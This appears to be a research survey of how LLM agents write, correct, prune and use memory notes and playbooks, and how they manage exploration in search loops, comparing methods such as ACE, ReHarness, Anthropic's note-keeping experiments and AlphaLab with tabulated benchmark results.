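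Finding the right passage is difficult even when the question names the subject. On their second benchmark, when Zhou and colleagues gave the model exactly the messages that contained the answer, its accuracy was more than 20 points higher than with the best search. Keyword search is also limited because the agent has to guess which words appear in the log. On a sample of 116 questions, *Is Grep All You Need?* (2026) finds that keyword search with grep generally did better than software that searches by meaning, but scores depended heavily on which harness ran the search.

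An agent may also have no reason to search, as on Thursday, when the request doesn't mention a failed build. In *RAG in a Trenchcoat*, Ce Zhang (2026) tested memory systems on 100 situations like this, where the agent could succeed only by applying a rule or pattern that the request never mentioned. Systems that stored separate facts were best at applying rules but lost the form of patterns that someone had shown but not stated. A system that stored summaries of longer passages was best at picking up those patterns. It also retrieved the rules, but the model often failed to act on them until Zhang displayed them more prominently. A note that loads at the start of every session avoids part of this problem, because the agent doesn't have to think to look for it.

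General lessons are harder still, because no single entry in the log may contain them. Ten failed builds could all show that comparing package versions first would have saved time, even though the agent never wrote this down in any session. A search for "package versions" would return ten separate incidents. A recursive model could infer the rule from them, but someone would have to ask it to, and repeating the work in every session would be wasteful. It would make more sense to save the rule in a note, with pointers to the ten builds so that a later agent can check it.

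## How agents write, correct and prune notes across tasks

An agent has to write the rule about comparing package versions from a handful of failed builds, notice later if it is wrong, and remove it if the project changes. Early note-keeping methods dealt mainly with writing notes. Researchers have since turned to correcting and removing them, because an agent with bad notes can do much worse than an agent with none.

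### From reflections to playbooks

Reflexion, published by Noah Shinn and colleagues in 2023, has a model write a short comment on why an attempt failed and read it before trying again. Dynamic Cheatsheet, by Mirac Suzgun and colleagues, carries lessons over to other tasks. The model keeps one document of strategies and pieces of code, rewrites it as it finishes tasks, and can judge which attempts worked without outside feedback. Rewriting the whole document is risky, and the playbook that collapsed on AppWorld came from this method.

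Zhang and colleagues designed Agentic Context Engineering (ACE) so that no model ever rewrites the whole playbook. The work falls to three roles, which can all be the same model with different instructions:

1. The Generator attempts a task with the playbook in its context and points out which items helped or misled it.
2. The Reflector reads the log of the attempt, along with any test results or correct answers, and works out what lessons follow.
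3. The Curator turns those lessons into a few short new items.

Ordinary code then adds the new items to the playbook. Each item has an identifier and two counters, which record how often the agent marked it helpful and how often harmful. An update can change one item without changing the others. The code also compares items by meaning and merges near-duplicates.

For example, the Reflector might draw two lessons from the log of Monday's failed build: keep the date library at 4.1, and compare package versions before trying anything else. The Curator would add each as a separate item. If the date library item helped on Thursday, its "helpful" counter would go up by one and its wording would stay the same.

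Zhang and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.1 in all three roles, so the lessons did not come from a stronger model. The table shows their results when the agent updated its notes after each test task. In FiNER, the agent has to choose the right label, out of 139, for items in financial documents, and in Formula it has to do financial calculations.

| Method | AppWorld | FiNER | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
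| No playbook | 42.4% | 70.7% | 67.5% |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet, with correct answers | – | 74.2% | 69.5% |
| ACE, with correct answers | – | 76.7% | 76.5% |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet, without them | 51.9% | 68.3% | 62.5% |
| ACE, without them | 59.5% | 67.3% | 78.5% |

The agent made its 17-point gain on AppWorld on tasks it had not seen before. ACE had first practised on separate training tasks, but it scored 56.1% even without that practice. When it practised only on the training tasks, with correct answers, it reached 59.4%. A version with no Reflector and only one pass through those tasks still scored 55.1%, so most of the gain came from writing down separate lessons and keeping them, which is the simplest part of the method.

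A long playbook also costs less to use than its length suggests, because it changes little between calls and the provider can cache it. In a test with GPT-5.1, 91.8% of the input tokens came from the cache, which cut the input cost by 82.6%.

### How good the feedback has to be

Without the correct answers, both methods did worse on FiNER than the same model with no playbook. ACE didn't need the answers on AppWorld because a failed program usually produces an error message. A model that mislabels a line of a financial report gets no such message, and the Reflector may turn its mistake into a rule. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that both methods depend on reliable feedback.

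Feedback can be accurate and still too coarse. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth*, ran ACE on AppWorld with the open model Qwen3.8-27B and gave the Reflector only a pass or fail result for each task. The Reflector wrote a rule that the agent should always give a concrete, non-empty answer when it finishes a task, but many AppWorld tasks require an action and no answer. With this rule and others like it in the context, the agent gave an unwanted answer on 69.0% of those tasks, compared with 37.5% without them.

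The Reflector tagged the rule as helpful 123 times and never as harmful. Every task ends with the step the rule describes, so the rule got credit whenever a task went well, whether or not it had helped. When the researchers instead showed the Reflector which individual tests had failed, it wrote no such rule.

### Measuring what a playbook does

Pham and colleagues built three ACE playbooks for each of eleven combinations of model, benchmark and feedback type. On the household tasks of ALFWorld, one playbook raised Qwen3.8-27B's success from 74.9% to 97.5%. On AppWorld with pass-or-fail feedback, all three playbooks lowered success, the worst from 78.4% to about 9%. With more detailed feedback on AppWorld, the three playbooks scored 82.5%, 58.9% and 30.0%, although they differed only in the order of the training tasks and chance variation in the model's output.

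ACE's small edits did not make it safer than Dynamic Cheatsheet here. Across the eight settings with results for both, the average was 61.3% with Dynamic Cheatsheet, 51.6% with ACE and 53.8% with no playbook. However, most of the gap comes from the AppWorld setting with the harmful rule. Without that setting, the averages are 58.2%, 56.3% and 50.3%, respectively, so both methods usually helped.

An agent can't find a harmful rule by looking back over its work if it had the rule in its context every time. It needs to know how it would have done otherwise. Pham and colleagues' method, Randomized Block Curation, finds out in much the same way as a drug trial:

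1. It groups the lessons into eight blocks by topic.
2. For each practice task, it tosses a coin for every block to decide whether the agent sees it.
3. It compares the agent's success with and without each block.

If y is the score on a practice task, the estimated effect of a block is

average y with the block − average y without it

If the agent succeeds on 62% of practice tasks when it sees the block about finishing tasks and on 74% when it doesn't, the block's effect is −12 percentage points. The other blocks don't bias this estimate, because each of them is present about half the time in both groups. We can therefore estimate the effects of all eight blocks from the same set of practice tasks. Leaving out one block at a time would take 4.5 times as many attempts for the same precision.

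Even with coin tosses, it is also hard to test lessons one by one. The standard error of each estimate is about 2σ/√n, where n is the number of attempts and σ is the standard deviation of scores on the same task. With σ = 0.4 and 400 attempts, that is 2 × 0.4/20 = 0.04, or four percentage points. One lesson rarely changes overall success by that much, but a block of related lessons may.

The method keeps the blocks with positive effects, up to 40% of the playbook's original length. It does this for three playbooks, then tests seven options on fresh practice tasks and gives the agent the one that scores best. The options are the three shortened playbooks, the three whole ones, and no playbook. These are the average results over 19 settings, eleven with ACE and eight with Dynamic Cheatsheet.

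| What the agent gets | Success |
|---|---|
| No playbook | 54.1% |
| The whole playbook | 55.5% |
| The lessons that the agent itself rated highest | 53.8% |
| The best blocks from one playbook | 61.6% |
| The best whole playbook of three, or none | 66.4% |
| The best of all seven options | 66.9% |

Choosing lessons by the agent's own ratings worked no better than choosing them at random, which scored 53.9%. Most of the improvement came from growing three playbooks, testing them and allowing the option of using none. Removing bad blocks added only half a point on average, but it helped more when playbooks got long. After up to ten passes through the training tasks, Qwen3.8-27B averaged 46.6% on AppWorld with detailed feedback when it used whole playbooks, compared with 78.4% when it used no playbook. With only the selected blocks it scored 84.9%, so the long playbooks did contain good advice.

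All this requires practice tasks that resemble the real work and have known outcomes. A coding agent could repeat old tasks and run their tests, but an agent that negotiates with suppliers can't repeat a negotiation to find out how it would have gone without a particular note.

### Revising a note after using it

An agent that can't practise can still learn from how well its notes work during real tasks. Xiao, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recurrent Harness for Agentic Continual Learning* that most systems write a note after a task but seldom revise it based on how it performs. Their system, ReHarness, revisits the notes an agent has just used.

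In their example, an agent correctly sorts the numbers 3, 7 and 4 in descending order and writes the note "put larger numbers first". The next task asks for ascending order, but the note leads the agent to sort the numbers the wrong way. An ordinary system would now add a second note with the opposite advice and keep the first, which could mislead the agent again. ReHarness works as follows:

1. The harness finds the five notes from the most similar earlier tasks, and the agent attempts the new task with those notes in its context.
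2. Once the result is known, a model rereads each of the five notes together with the log it came from and the log of the new task. It rewrites the note so that it would have been more useful.
3. The model writes a note about the new task, using the revised notes as examples of how to write one.

In the second step, the model can use the new task to find what was wrong with a note, but anything it adds must come from the note's original log. In the log for the sorting task, the request was for descending order, so the model changes the note to "larger first only if descending".

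The same procedure could repair Monday's note about the date library. If the agent followed the note and failed a later task that needed version 4.2, the model would find the compiler requirement in Monday's log and add it to the note.

Xiao and colleagues tested ReHarness with Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash on 16 series of tasks, without separate practice or second attempts. The table shows the average gain across the three models, normalised so that zero means no improvement over the same model without memory. CL-Bench includes database questions, programming and poker. MemoryBench consists of writing tasks, and MemoryArena has linked tasks such as planning a trip.

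| What the agent gets | CL-Bench | MemoryBench | MemoryArena | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE playbook | 0.055 | 0.032 | 0.041 | 0.043 |
| Every earlier log | 0.241 | 0.025 | 0.226 | 0.164 |
| The five most relevant logs | 0.208 | 0.038 | 0.259 | 0.168 |
| ReHarness notes | 0.256 | 0.107 | 0.357 | 0.240 |

Raw logs did better overall than every other kind of notes in the study, as they did in several of the comparisons between search and memory systems. ReHarness is an exception, although on CL-Bench it barely beats giving the model every log. ACE's low score may be partly due to the test's rules, because its designers usually let it practise first and go through the same tasks several times.

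ReHarness still relies on a model's judgement of why an attempt failed. The cause is obvious in the sorting example, but when an agent loses a hand of poker, its notes may have been wrong or it may have been unlucky, and a model that sees only one hand can't be sure which.

### Letting the model decide what to write

Anthropic has tested how well Claude models keep notes when given very little instruction. In one experiment, described by 机器之心, Claude answered a series of questions by searching a database. It started each question in a new session, with only a folder of notes from earlier ones. After answering, it was given the correct answer and could write a note for later questions.

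A model can use this feedback to record a mistake, guess the cause, test the guess and turn the result into a rule. Older models stopped partway:

| Model | What it wrote |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Many separate files of untested guesses |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One reference document that began to mark which facts it had checked |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Answers marked as confirmed, and corrections to wrong ones |
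| Claude Opus 5 | Mostly rules with the evidence for them, earlier answers, and warnings about pitfalls |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | Tested rules for answering later questions |

Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 scored about the same as Opus 5 with notes but slightly higher without them, so the notes helped them slightly less. Better notes therefore don't always bring a larger benefit, because a better model also does better without notes.

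Anthropic also tried giving the models rules about what to store. Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 clearly benefited from their notes when told only that a folder was available, but lost most of that benefit when told to record only failures. This may be because correct answers are useful too. For example, a model that has found out which table holds customer refunds has to find out again if it isn't allowed to record successes.

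More specific instructions did help the older Sonnet 4.6, which read its notes less than half the time before answering. Its score nearly doubled when Anthropic told it to read the notes first and test its guesses. Sonnet 5 read its notes first about nine times in ten without being told to.

This trust in the model's judgement seems to conflict with Pham and colleagues' finding that agents can't tell good lessons from bad ones. But the two studies differ in both models and feedback. Pham and colleagues used open models with 9 to 31 billion parameters. Claude learned the correct answer after every question and could check a guess against the database, while Qwen on AppWorld sometimes learned only that it had failed. Neither study gave weak and strong models the same range of feedback, so we can't tell how much each difference matters.

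Models had to be more selective about what they stored in Anthropic's experiment with the video game *Pokémon Red*. Both 机器之心 and 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构*, report the results for two models after about 10,000 steps. The older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had written 413 files and earned one badge, the game's marker of progress. Claude Fable 5 had nine files, plus one summarising its goals, and four badges.

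Sonnet 3.7 created a file for every battle, item and character it encountered. Many of these files soon went out of date, and it spent more and more of its time reading and reorganising them. At one point it created six files and deleted nine in 17 steps without making a move in the game. Fable 5 left out anything the screen already showed, such as its position or money, and wrote down plans, routes and rules it had worked out.

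This doesn't show that having fewer files caused the faster progress, because Fable 5 is a much better model in other ways. Its notes were also not always well supported. After seven failed attempts to catch a Magikarp, which is very easy to catch, it changed the timing of its button presses and succeeded at once. It then wrote a rule to change the timing after three or more failures. Catching creatures in this game depends partly on chance, so one success is weak evidence that the timing mattered.

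### Reviewing the logs between sessions

The notes a model writes during a task are easier to judge afterwards, when the outcome is known and the full log is available. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced a scheduled review of this kind, called "dreaming". According to The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn*, each run can read up to 100 past sessions. It builds a new set of notes without duplicates or outdated entries and leaves the originals intact, so a developer can go back to them if a run goes wrong.

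In the *Pokémon* experiment, dreaming corrected a wrong note. To cross a mountain from west to east, Claude had to avoid a one-way ledge near the western entrance that led back to the road it had come from. It used a nearby building as a landmark but wrote that the building was on the eastern side, so it mistakenly recorded the crossing as finished.

Anthropic ran dreaming on a copy of the notes from that point. Claude compared them with the log, found the mistake and rewrote the note. With the corrected note, it went straight back to the mountain and reached the next city, whereas with the original it fell down the ledge three times, retreated to an earlier town and never reached the city. This was a single case, chosen because the note was wrong, so it shows that a review can catch such an error but not how often it does. The correction was possible because the log contained the building's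 real position, and a review can't correct a mistake if the log gives no sign of it.

Dreaming can also organise information that is spread over many documents. Anthropic used about 350,000 internal files, or 420 million tokens, from Stainless, a software company it had bought. Over as many as 128 sessions, Claude Opus 5 read the files and built a wiki, a set of linked pages about different subjects, which it extended and corrected as it went on. Anthropic then asked 25 questions and measured how many of the grading criteria the answers met:

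| What Claude could use | Criteria met |
|---|---|
| Wiki from 2 sessions | 13% |
| Wiki from 128 sessions | 48% |
| Search of the original files | 53% |
| Search and the full wiki | 61% |

So the wiki was a worse source than the documents, but it helped Claude search them. Using both also took about 20,000 fewer tokens per question than search alone. That doesn't include the tokens used to build the wiki, as *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* notes. The eight-point difference comes from only 25 questions, so a different set might have given a noticeably different result.

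Wikis gave mixed results on legal documents. On 24 questions about company mergers, more than half of which required information from several documents, Claude scored 87% with a wiki and 73% with search alone. On another task, where a single document usually contained what Claude needed, the wiki made no clear difference. In a third case, Claude turned ten documents totalling 115 kilobytes into a 68-page wiki of 203 kilobytes, which was larger than the originals and hardly a summary.

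These results help explain why Kumar found that dreaming gave strong models nothing beyond what they could get by querying the log. If the answer is in one place, a good search is usually enough. A review in advance helps more when an answer requires many documents, or when the agent would otherwise trust a wrong note and never check the log.

How well a review works also depends on what the agents know about its purpose. When several agents built a wiki for a simulated company acquisition, they wrote to one shared table of contract terms and overwrote each other's entries. A report based on this wiki covered only 41 of the 57 facts the graders were looking for. Claude then looked at what had gone wrong and changed the instructions so that one agent wrote a separate page for each contract and quoted the terms word for word. The next report covered more of the facts.

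### When the facts change

Monday's note about the date library will be out of date once the accounting project gets a newer compiler. An agent that can't remove outdated notes may do better with no memory.

*TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), the study that Bronsdon cites, tested agents on simulated tasks in which the best way to use a tool changed partway through. An agent that only added to its memory scored 21%, lower than the 31% scored by an agent with no memory. The paper's own system, which withdraws notes that stop working, scored 95% after the change. Fixed programs stood in for a language model so that the test measured only the memory. A real model might notice that its notes were out of date and ignore them, so the harm could be smaller in practice.

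A memory that replaced each note with the latest successful method also scored 21%. An agent that follows the old advice keeps failing, so it never has the success that would replace the note. A harness therefore has to count failures against a note as well as look for a better method.

Zhou and colleagues' system does this by giving each note a subject, a claim and a count of how often later evidence has supported or contradicted it. With s supporting results and f contradicting ones, its estimate that the note is still valid is

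q = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

This is the formula from the example of the two repair methods. The system withdraws a note if q falls below 0.3 after at least five results. On its own, this rule would react slowly. If a note had worked seven times, the system would keep it through 17 failures in a row and withdraw it only after the eighteenth, when q falls to 8/27, or 0.296. So the system also withdraws a note if its recent success rate is below 0.34. If it looks at the last three results, two failures are enough.

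The system moves withdrawn notes to an archive that ordinary searches skip. It can restore a note if the old conditions return, for example if the accounting team has to go back to the old compiler.

To replace an old note, a harness also has to match it to a new one about the same thing. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested this with real facts that had changed over time, such as which team an athlete plays for. Similarity search returned an outdated version first 53% of the time, because both versions matched the question equally well. Overwriting the old version raised the share of correct first results to 97% when every statement used the person's full name. When later statements used only a short form, such as a surname, that share fell to 17%, and looser name matching raised it to 71%.

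Sorting the results by date is easier and put the current version first about 93% of the time. But the old version usually stayed in the top five, where it can still mislead the model. In one comparison, two memories returned the same first result for every question, but one also returned more outdated versions. That difference alone changed one model's accuracy by 65.6 points when the text showed no dates.

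Stronger models cope better with conflicts between old and current information. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave models four statements, one of them correct, and then replaced an irrelevant statement with an obsolete version of the correct one. Accuracy fell from 100% to 44.6% for the older Qwen2.5 and to 87.8% for Qwen3-14B. Keeping the old version out of the context is safer than relying on either model to ignore it.

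Removing outdated notes doesn't ensure that the agent uses the current ones. In difficult tests in *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), agents had the latest correct value in their retrieved notes 55 times but acted on it only 30 times, and better search made almost no difference.

A change can also affect notes that never mention it. The agent might have concluded from "Keep the date library at 4.1" that the accounting program can't support a new calendar format, and saved that as a separate note. Correcting the first note would leave the second in place. In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026), models answered 90.7% of questions correctly when the original fact had been fixed but an outdated conclusion remained, and 99.6% when the conclusion was gone too. The gap grew when the correction came later, because the agent had drawn more conclusions from the mistake. If each note listed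 the notes it relied on, the harness could find these conclusions and have the agent recheck them.

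## Whether models can try, discard and record solutions systematically

So far the agent has mostly used its notes to do familiar work better. On a hard problem it may need dozens of attempts before anything works, and it then has to record in its notes what it has tried. The agent could remember all three of its attempts to fix Monday's failing build because they fitted easily in its context window, but a search with five hundred attempts needs more organisation.

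### The search loop

A systematic search looks roughly like this:

```
best = the starting solution
log  = empty

repeat until the budget runs out:
    start  = choose an earlier attempt to build on     # model or harness
    idea   = propose a change to it, given the log     # model
    if the log rules out idea: go back to the top      # model or harness
    result = run idea and measure how well it works    # harness
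    if result beats best: best = idea                  # harness
    add idea, result and likely reason to the log      # model writes, harness stores
```

Only the model can propose ideas and explain failures, but a program could do or enforce the other steps in the loop. In many agents the model controls the whole loop, so it can fail to read the log or accept an idea without testing it.

An agent's hardest decision is when to give up on an idea. It may drop a good idea after one unlucky result, or use up its budget by never dropping a poor one. Researchers call this the trade-off between exploration (trying uncertain options to learn about them) and exploitation (using the best option so far).

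### Five buttons

The simplest test of this trade-off is the multi-armed bandit. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) gave models a choice of five buttons. One button gave a reward 60% of the time, and each of the others did so 40% of the time. In each round, the model pressed one button and was told only whether that button had given a reward.

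An obvious strategy is to press each button once and then always press the one with the best average. But suppose the best button doesn't pay on its first press and at least one of the others does. The best button's average is now 0, and the other button's average can never fall back to 0, so the agent never presses the best button again. The chance of this is

0.4 × (1 − 0.6⁴) ≈ 0.35

Good algorithms avoid this trap by giving extra weight to buttons they have seldom pressed.

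GPT-4 often failed in a similar way when it was given a plain list of past rounds and had to answer at once. In more than 60% of 20 runs, each 500 rounds long, it stopped pressing the best button early on. The researchers tried many other prompts with GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, but only one worked. That prompt, used with GPT-4, included a hint to explore, an instruction to reason step by step, and, in place of the list, a summary computed by ordinary code of how often the model had pressed each button and each button's average payout.

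The summary's effect is less certain than the researchers suggest. In 40 runs of 200 rounds, GPT-4 ignored the best button throughout the second half in about one run with the summary and about five with the raw list, a difference that could be chance. It also earned slightly more with the raw list. The researchers expect ignoring the best button to reduce earnings more in longer runs, which is reasonable, but they didn't test these two prompts for longer.

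Counts and averages are a sufficient summary for this problem, as they were for the two methods of repairing a file. In most real searches, though, there are many options and the agent has tried each only once or twice. Krishnamurthy and colleagues point out that counts and averages help much less in that situation.

Later studies found similar weaknesses. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (2025) reports that models could pick the best option from a history of results on small problems but did worse on medium-sized ones. Summary statistics helped, as did using a reasoning model, though that cost more. In *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025), models often settled early on a poor option unless explicitly prompted to explore.

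### When the options have names

Unlike identical buttons, an agent's ideas have names that mean something to it. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) tested whether names affect how models explore. In one version, the model chooses which of three fields to farm. Each field's yield never changes, so the model can find the best field by trying each one once. The harness shows the model the average yield of every field it has tried.

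The researchers named the fields with random characters, with accurate labels ("Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest"), or with the labels for the best and worst fields swapped. The table shows how much of the avoidable loss each model incurred, from 0 if it always chose the best field to 1 if it always chose the worst.

| | Random names | Accurate labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.71 |
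| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| UCB1 (a standard algorithm that ignores names) | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Qwen explored as well as the standard algorithm when the names were random, but when the labels were swapped, it mostly kept farming the field called "Highest", even though it yielded 25 and another field yielded 75. The summary of past results couldn't help because it contained nothing about fields the model had never tried. Gemini did much better with the swapped labels, but its loss rose to 0.56 when it had to recommend clothes and its general knowledge pointed to the wrong item.

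The models explored far more when the results were negative numbers. A yield of 25 looks acceptable when there is no sign that 75 is possible, whereas a loss suggests that something is wrong.

Swapped labels are artificial, and accurate labels helped two of the three models a lot. Expectations from training are usually useful in a search, but they do harm when the model never tests them. The strongest models of 2026 may be more careful, and none of these three is among them.

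### Loops that keep only improvements

In machine learning, people now leave agents to run experiments unattended, a practice called autoresearch. In Andrej Karpathy's open-source program of that name, a model repeatedly changes the code that trains a small neural network, the harness trains the network, and each change stays only if the score improves.

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes a loop with the same rule. The agent must also read its log at the start of each session and add to it before every experiment. The paper acknowledges that the rule "structurally imposes greedy hill-climbing". For example, a larger network might do better only with a lower learning rate. If the agent tries the larger network first, the score falls and the harness reverts the change, so the agent finds the good combination only if it tries both changes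 at once.

In *ALPHALAB*, Hogan, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared their own system with a loop like this. GPT-5.2 made 50 attempts to improve the training of a small language model, and three of them raised the score. On a traffic forecasting task, the loop's best result after 50 attempts was slightly worse than GPT-5.2's result from a single attempt without search. Each result comes from a single run, so luck may have played a part.

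### How often agents repeat a failure

Other agents search a tree of programs, in which each new attempt branches off an earlier one and the agent can return to any branch. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (Au, Acherjee and colleagues, 2026) studied two of them, AIDE and ML-Master, on nine prediction tasks, mostly from Kaggle competitions. Both agents used GPT-5-mini and had two hours per run.

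When one of AIDE's programs crashed, the error message was available only in the attempt to repair that program. AIDE could then make the same mistake on another branch, for example by using an option that the installed version of a library no longer accepts. In 46% of its attempts, AIDE ran into a bug it had already encountered in the same run.

Au and colleagues added a shared list of bugs. After each crash, the harness shortens the error message to its type and cause. If a later attempt fixes the bug, the harness records the fix too. It then includes the list of what to avoid and what to use instead in every new attempt.

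| | AIDE | AIDE with the shared list |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that hit a known bug | 46% | 7.8% |
| Attempts that ran without an error | 54.7% | 79.0% |
| Average tries needed to get past a bug | 6.4 | 1.4 |
| Runs with no valid answer (of 90) | 17 | 0 |
| Runs that beat 90% of human entrants (of 90) | 22 | 38 |

So most of the repetition was the harness's fault. GPT-5-mini avoided known bugs quite reliably once it could see them.

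A record can also be too brief to help. In another experiment, a change meant to improve ML-Master led the agent to write code that crashed. Its memory recorded the crash but not the reason, and the agent kept trying variations of the same broken code.

Even without bugs, models often write nearly the same program again and again, so a tree with many branches may contain only a few different ideas. Au and colleagues could not fix this, but they did improve the choice of branch with a method called Thompson sampling. The harness gives each branch two numbers, α and β, which both start at 1. After an attempt with reward r, between 0 for a crash and 1 for an excellent score, it updates them:

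α ← α + r  and  β ← β + (1 − r)

The harness chooses a branch by drawing a random number for each from its Beta(α, β) distribution, whose average is α/(α + β), and taking the highest. A branch with one excellent result and four crashes has α = 2 and β = 5, so its draw beats an untried branch's 2/7 of the time, or about 29%. The harness therefore usually picks the untried branch over the old one, but not always.

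With the same number of starting programs, this reduced AIDE's runs without a result from 33 to 15 out of 90. It hardly changed the best scores, probably because choosing better among similar programs has limited benefit.

### AlphaLab's playbook

AlphaLab, which Hogan and colleagues built at Morgan Stanley, gives the search a written memory. A model acting as the Strategist proposes experiments, others acting as Workers program and analyse them, and ordinary code schedules them on GPUs. After each round, the Strategist updates a playbook that every later Strategist and Worker reads.

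In one task, AlphaLab had 50 experiments to find the best small language model it could train in 20 minutes. With Claude Opus 4.6, the playbook grew to about 2,500 words. Early entries recommended deep networks with 20 layers. After deep networks did badly in experiments 15 to 20, Claude withdrew the advice and wrote that 14 or more layers were too deep for the time limit.

This correction was based on evidence, but the new rule was too strong. In the same set of experiments, one 16-layer network did better than most of the 12-layer ones and came within about 3% of the best result. The experiments also differed in other ways besides depth, so they couldn't show exactly at what depth a network becomes too deep.

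The playbooks also list things not to attempt. When AlphaLab tried to write small, fast programs for graphics chips, GPT-5.2 found that its versions of one operation, convolution, ran at 0.05 to 0.73 times the speed of the existing software. It told later Workers not to attempt convolution and cancelled the remaining experiments on it. It also adopted a rule to drop a technique after two failures on similar tasks. The rule saves money when failures are as clear as these, but two failures are weak evidence when results are noisy.

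Hogan and colleagues also ran the language-model task without the playbook. The table shows the best results with GPT-5.2, measured by how many bits the trained model needs to encode each byte of new text, so lower is better.

| Method | Best result |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 1.248 |
| Loop that keeps only improvements, 50 attempts | 1.020 |
| AlphaLab without a playbook, 50 experiments | 0.994 |
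| AlphaLab with a playbook, 50 experiments | 0.964 to 1.020 in five runs (average 0.994) |

The paper concludes that removing the playbook made the result 2.5% worse, but it compares the run without a playbook to only one full run, which scored 0.970. The average of the five full runs is the same as the result without a playbook. One run without a playbook is too few to show that the playbook was useless, but it gives no sign that the playbook helped.

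A playbook may even narrow the search. On traffic forecasting, Claude Opus 4.6 settled on one type of network after about ten experiments and spent the remaining 40 refining it. Fourteen of those 40 adjusted the forecasts after the network had produced them, with no real improvement. Claude never tried the type of network that GPT-5.2 found best, although its own choice ended with a slightly lower error. Hogan and colleagues estimate that about one campaign in five would benefit from a person redirecting the Strategist.

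### Recording dead ends with their causes

Repeating a failure wastes more time when each experiment takes days. *Auto-RecSys* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta for improving the very large models that recommend content to users. A training job can fail after hours because of an incompatible software package or the wrong type of chip, and the session that started it may have ended by then.

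Auto-RecSys keeps a playbook for each recommendation model. When an experiment ends, the system goes through the log and records each dead end with the error, its cause and the fix that worked. In one case, a feature's name in the running program differed from its name in the database. The playbook states such lessons as "DO NOT" instructions, which the agent reads at the start of every session. Because each entry includes the cause, a later agent can check whether the entry still applies, which wasn't possible with Monday's note about the date library.

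The system also divides the loop more strictly than AlphaLab does. Each idea has its own file that records whether it is at the stage of implementation, validation, training, debugging or analysis. The model decides what to do and diagnoses problems, but only a script can move an idea to the next stage, and only if the requirements are met. Li and colleagues report that experiments run more reliably as the playbooks mature. People guide the system through its first experiments on each model, so this improvement partly reflects what they taught it.

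A harness can also require the agent to use its record. In *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch* (2026), agents with access to a bank of earlier results must fill in three fields about that bank for every experiment they plan. After each result, the agent must explicitly choose whether to retry, change the method, narrow the claim, abandon the route or stop.

### Working out the rules of an unknown game

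ARC-AGI-3 tests this kind of search with games on a grid. The agent gets no instructions and has to discover what each action does, what the goal is and how to reach it. The score depends on how many levels the agent completes and how many actions it needs compared with people playing for the first time, so careless experiments lower the score.

Furgale, Klingler and colleagues (2026), in *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents Native Python Object-Oriented Agents*, tested a harness called NOOA on the 25 public games. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.1% with NOOA. The ARC Prize organisation, which runs the benchmark, had measured 13.3% for the same model on its own.

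In NOOA, a 50-line text of instructions tells the agent to write a program that imitates the game. The program has two main parts:

z = encode(grid)  and  z′ = predict(z, action)

The first part, `encode`, reduces the picture to the few facts that matter, and the second, `predict`, works out what those facts will be after an action. Suppose that pressing "up" moves a red block. The agent might write `encode` to find the block's position and `predict` to move it up one row. Later, the block is below a grey cell and doesn't move when the agent presses "up". The prediction was wrong, so the agent adds a rule that grey cells are walls. Once its predictions are reliable, it can try thousands of sequences of moves in its own program and play only the best one in the real game.

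The agent has to state a prediction with every set of moves, so each turn is an experiment. In one game, an agent was partway through a plan of 42 moves when it checked its program against twenty real screens. They matched, and the agent went on to complete all six levels.

The gap between 13.3% and 85.1% is too large to credit to this method alone. The two tests had different budgets, and NOOA also let the model run code and gave it a memory system that brought up relevant notes before each turn. The paper's controlled comparisons used the older GPT-5.5:

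| GPT-5.5 in NOOA | Score |
|---|---|
| Instructions to write a game program, with the memory system | 50.2% |
| Instructions to form and test hypotheses, with the memory system | 41.7% |
| Instructions to write a game program, with plain text files as memory | 38.4% |

The instructions to write a program added about 8 points and the memory system about 12, in one run of each version. The agents often didn't follow the instructions fully. Furgale and colleagues examined one set of 25 games and found that the agents used their programs to predict, plan and check in only five. In ten, they used the programs only to read the screen.

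### Whether the agent needed a program

*Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) reports that an agent that wrote and checked programs imitating the games solved 15 of the 25 games with GPT-5.5. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) then compared four versions of the method to find out which parts mattered. In the simplest version, the agent only had to keep a written description of the game. The second also required a program that imitates the game, and the third added regular prompts to simplify that program. The full version also supplied checking software that replayed every recorded move and compared the program's predicted screen with the real one, cell by cell. In all four versions, the agent could run code at any time.

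| Model and reasoning effort | Written description | Program | Program, simplified | Program, simplified and checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

Requiring a program without checking it lowered the score in three of the four rows. The full version always scored highest, beating a written description by 2 to 13 points, but switching from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 usually made a bigger difference. Rodionov ran each version once per game, so the smaller gaps may be due to chance.

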